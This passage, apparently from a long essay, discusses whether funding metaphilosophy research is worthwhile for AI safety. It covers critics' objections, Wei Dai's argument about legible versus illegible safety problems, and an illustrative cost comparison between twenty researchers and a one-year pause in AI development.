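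Mathematics has the same limits. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide every mathematical question, yet they understand mathematical reasoning extremely well. An account of philosophy could be equally valuable without answering every question. The critic similarly compared philosophy to training neural networks, where some methods are better than others even if none is best for every network. This comparison seems right, and it favours work on particular kinds of argument over a search for one grand theory.

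Another worry is that metaphilosophy is circular, since people have to do philosophy to find out how to do it. One commenter compared this to compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers used crude compilers to build better ones, and eventually compilers could compile themselves. People might similarly use today's rough ideas about good reasoning to reach slightly better ones. But programmers soon discover a bad compiler because programs crash, and philosophers have no comparably quick way to discover bad reasoning.

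That is close to the critic's strongest objection, that abstract reasoning needs regular contact with reality. The critic pointed out that even physicists who study fundamentals build particle accelerators and space telescopes, whereas clever young people who take up philosophy tend to keep at it until their funding runs out. The critic expected anyone who did solve metaphilosophy to become spectacularly effective, able to invent new kinds of science or found organisations that last for generations.

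This test of success would miss a good deal. A better method for deciding which minds can suffer might not help its inventor raise money, and plenty of people who founded lasting organisations had terrible moral views. But the advice about contact with reality is good. Tests with hidden flaws, old debates with hidden endings and measurements of AI models could all give researchers surprising results. Dai's slow progress on his own is also some evidence for the critic's view.

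Nobody has tried having five good researchers spend two years on such tests. If someone did, and the researchers produced nothing that helped anyone judge an argument better, that would be some evidence for the sceptics' view that the whole field is hopeless.

### More urgent dangers and a mixed portfolio

The same critic thought metaphilosophy was important but less urgent than AI safety and government regulation, because humanity might not survive the next few years and has to avoid extinction to reach the really good futures. The critic also worried about credibility, because it would sound absurd to tell a politician anxious about jobs, or someone anxious about their pension, that future superintelligences may do metaphilosophy badly. When Dai asked whether the topic was really that weird, the critic answered that it becomes alien to people one step outside Dai's circles.

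This is a good reason for most people in AI safety to work on something else, but a weaker reason for nobody to work on metaphilosophy. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, better philosophy is worth half as much as it would be if survival were certain, which is still a lot. Dai adds that studying metaphilosophy seems less likely to make things worse than anything else he could do about AI. The critic disagreed with his strategy but respected this as a moral position.

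In a July 2026 thread on LessWrong, two participants argued about where metaphilosophy belongs among other efforts. One thought that Dai's goal was either impossible or, in most cases, out of reach without superintelligence. This participant expected that philosophy and politics together, helped by bargains between people with different values, could secure perhaps 80–90% of the future's value much more easily than all of it. The participant did not object to some metaphilosophy with a much narrower scope than solving every problem, but worried that people would define a problem so broadly that it had no solution, then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with very large downsides, such as an AI pause.

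The other participant was asking for less than this reply assumed. They argued that most people should work on problems that look tractable, while a few prepare for the possibility that everyone else has misjudged the situation. They asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many. They added that saying existing plans cover the risk isn't enough, because metaphilosophy is partly about whether people are judging those plans badly. They also disliked the word "metaphilosophy", which puts many people off, and suggested alternatives such as "rigorous epistemology" and "taking responsibility".

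The warning about costly policies is a fair objection to pauses, because a problem that may be unsolvable is a poor reason to wait for its solution. It doesn't apply to funding a few researchers, which would cost so little that even a small chance of a useful finding would justify it. The two participants disagreed less than they seemed to, since one accepted narrow research and the other asked only that metaphilosophy have a place in the portfolio. They still disagreed about how narrow the research should be, as the defender of metaphilosophy feared that narrowing the scope too early would lead researchers back to the strategies they were supposed to question. A funder could allow for this by paying for several narrow projects and one or two broad ones.

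### Problems that leaders can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai argues that some work on AI safety could do harm. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they may release the AI anyway.

Suppose leaders will release an advanced AI as soon as every problem they understand looks solved. They understand the problem of keeping it under human control, which will take ten years to solve. They don't understand value corruption, an "illegible" problem that will take fifteen. They will release the AI in year ten, five years too early. If extra researchers solve the control problem in seven years, the release will be eight years too early. But if somebody explains value corruption to the leaders, they will wait until year fifteen. On this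 logic, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

The example depends on leaders being willing to wait. If competition forces them to release the AI in year eight whatever happens, solving the control problem in seven years would prevent a disaster, and explaining value corruption would achieve much less. One reader doubted Dai's premise, calling it "the halt assumption", and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company will sometimes stop for a problem it understands, but the pause lasted only eleven days.

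Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the same argument applies to making AI more capable, which would also be good if everyone else acted wisely. He also mentioned a counterargument he associates with Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve the easier, more visible problems to gain the skills for the obscure ones. It's hard to say how these effects balance, and it would be reckless to abandon work on controlling AI because of them. Dai's positive advice, to explain the neglected problem, is much safer because doing so is useful even if leaders won't wait for a full solution.

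Dai would rather philosophers first make the hard questions understandable to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public than begin by trying to solve them. The philosopher who had switched to AI safety agreed that this was valuable, mainly because people would then be more likely to use future AI to answer the questions, but doubted it would slow AI down.

The idea came to Dai when he wondered why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, even though Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in AI safety. He decided that he really wanted them to work on problems that others couldn't see. A reader pointed out that Carlsmith might make those problems visible to people at Anthropic, and Dai hoped he would.

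Demonstrations would probably persuade more leaders than essays would. For example, an experiment might show that two AI assistants moved similar groups of volunteers toward opposite views on digital minds, and that both groups felt they had reasoned well. A minister could find that alarming without having heard of metaphilosophy.

After readers asked for examples, Dai wrote *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of the problems he had tried to explain over the years. He thought some had become better known but that AI's philosophical competence was still largely illegible, and therefore neglected. He also suggested convincing leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist. That may be easier than explaining each problem, but it gives leaders no way to tell when the invisible problems are solved, so it could justify waiting forever.

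### Twenty researchers or a one-year pause

Suppose a funder pays twenty researchers $200,000 a year each, including expenses, for ten years. This comes to $40 million. Comparing this with a one-year worldwide pause in building more capable AI requires some guesses, so all the figures in this table are illustrative.

| | Twenty researchers for ten years | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if it goes ahead | $40 million | $400 billion |
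| Gain in the chance of a good future if it goes ahead | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Chance that a serious attempt succeeds in making it happen | 90% | 5% |
| Expected gain from the attempt | 0.09 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

The pause does ten times as much good here but costs ten thousand times as much, so research does a thousand times as much good per dollar. Even a sceptic might accept that research is the better use of money. The two would do equal good per dollar only if the researchers' chance of making the difference fell from one in a thousand to one in a million.

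The pause would still be worth its cost if a good future is worth over $40 trillion more than a bad one, because raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point would then be worth over $400 billion. For comparison, world output is already more than $100 trillion a year. The choice also looks different to a donor, who would pay only for a campaign for the pause. If the campaign also cost $40 million, its expected gain would be 0.05 points, compared with 0.09 for the research, and doubling the campaign's chance of success would reverse the order.

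Funding research is also easier to reverse than a pause. A funder who loses confidence after three years can stop and save the remaining $28 million. Governments can end a pause, but they can't reverse the deaths that occurred during it. However, research does nothing to stop companies and governments from making permanent mistakes with AI in the meantime. If advanced AI arrives after three years, the programme will have completed only 60 of its 200 person-years of work.

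A one-year pause would give the twenty researchers a combined twenty more years of work. A funder could get the same amount of work by spending $4 million to hire more people, but this would not provide the extra time to check it.

Researchers may be harder to find than money. Twenty would be 40% of the philosophers Ord counted around effective altruism and AI safety, and many of those are doing other useful work. A funder could start with five people for two years, for $2 million, and use some of that time to train others. If the first five researchers' tests helped outsiders catch bad arguments they would otherwise have believed, the funder would have a reason to hire the other fifteen.
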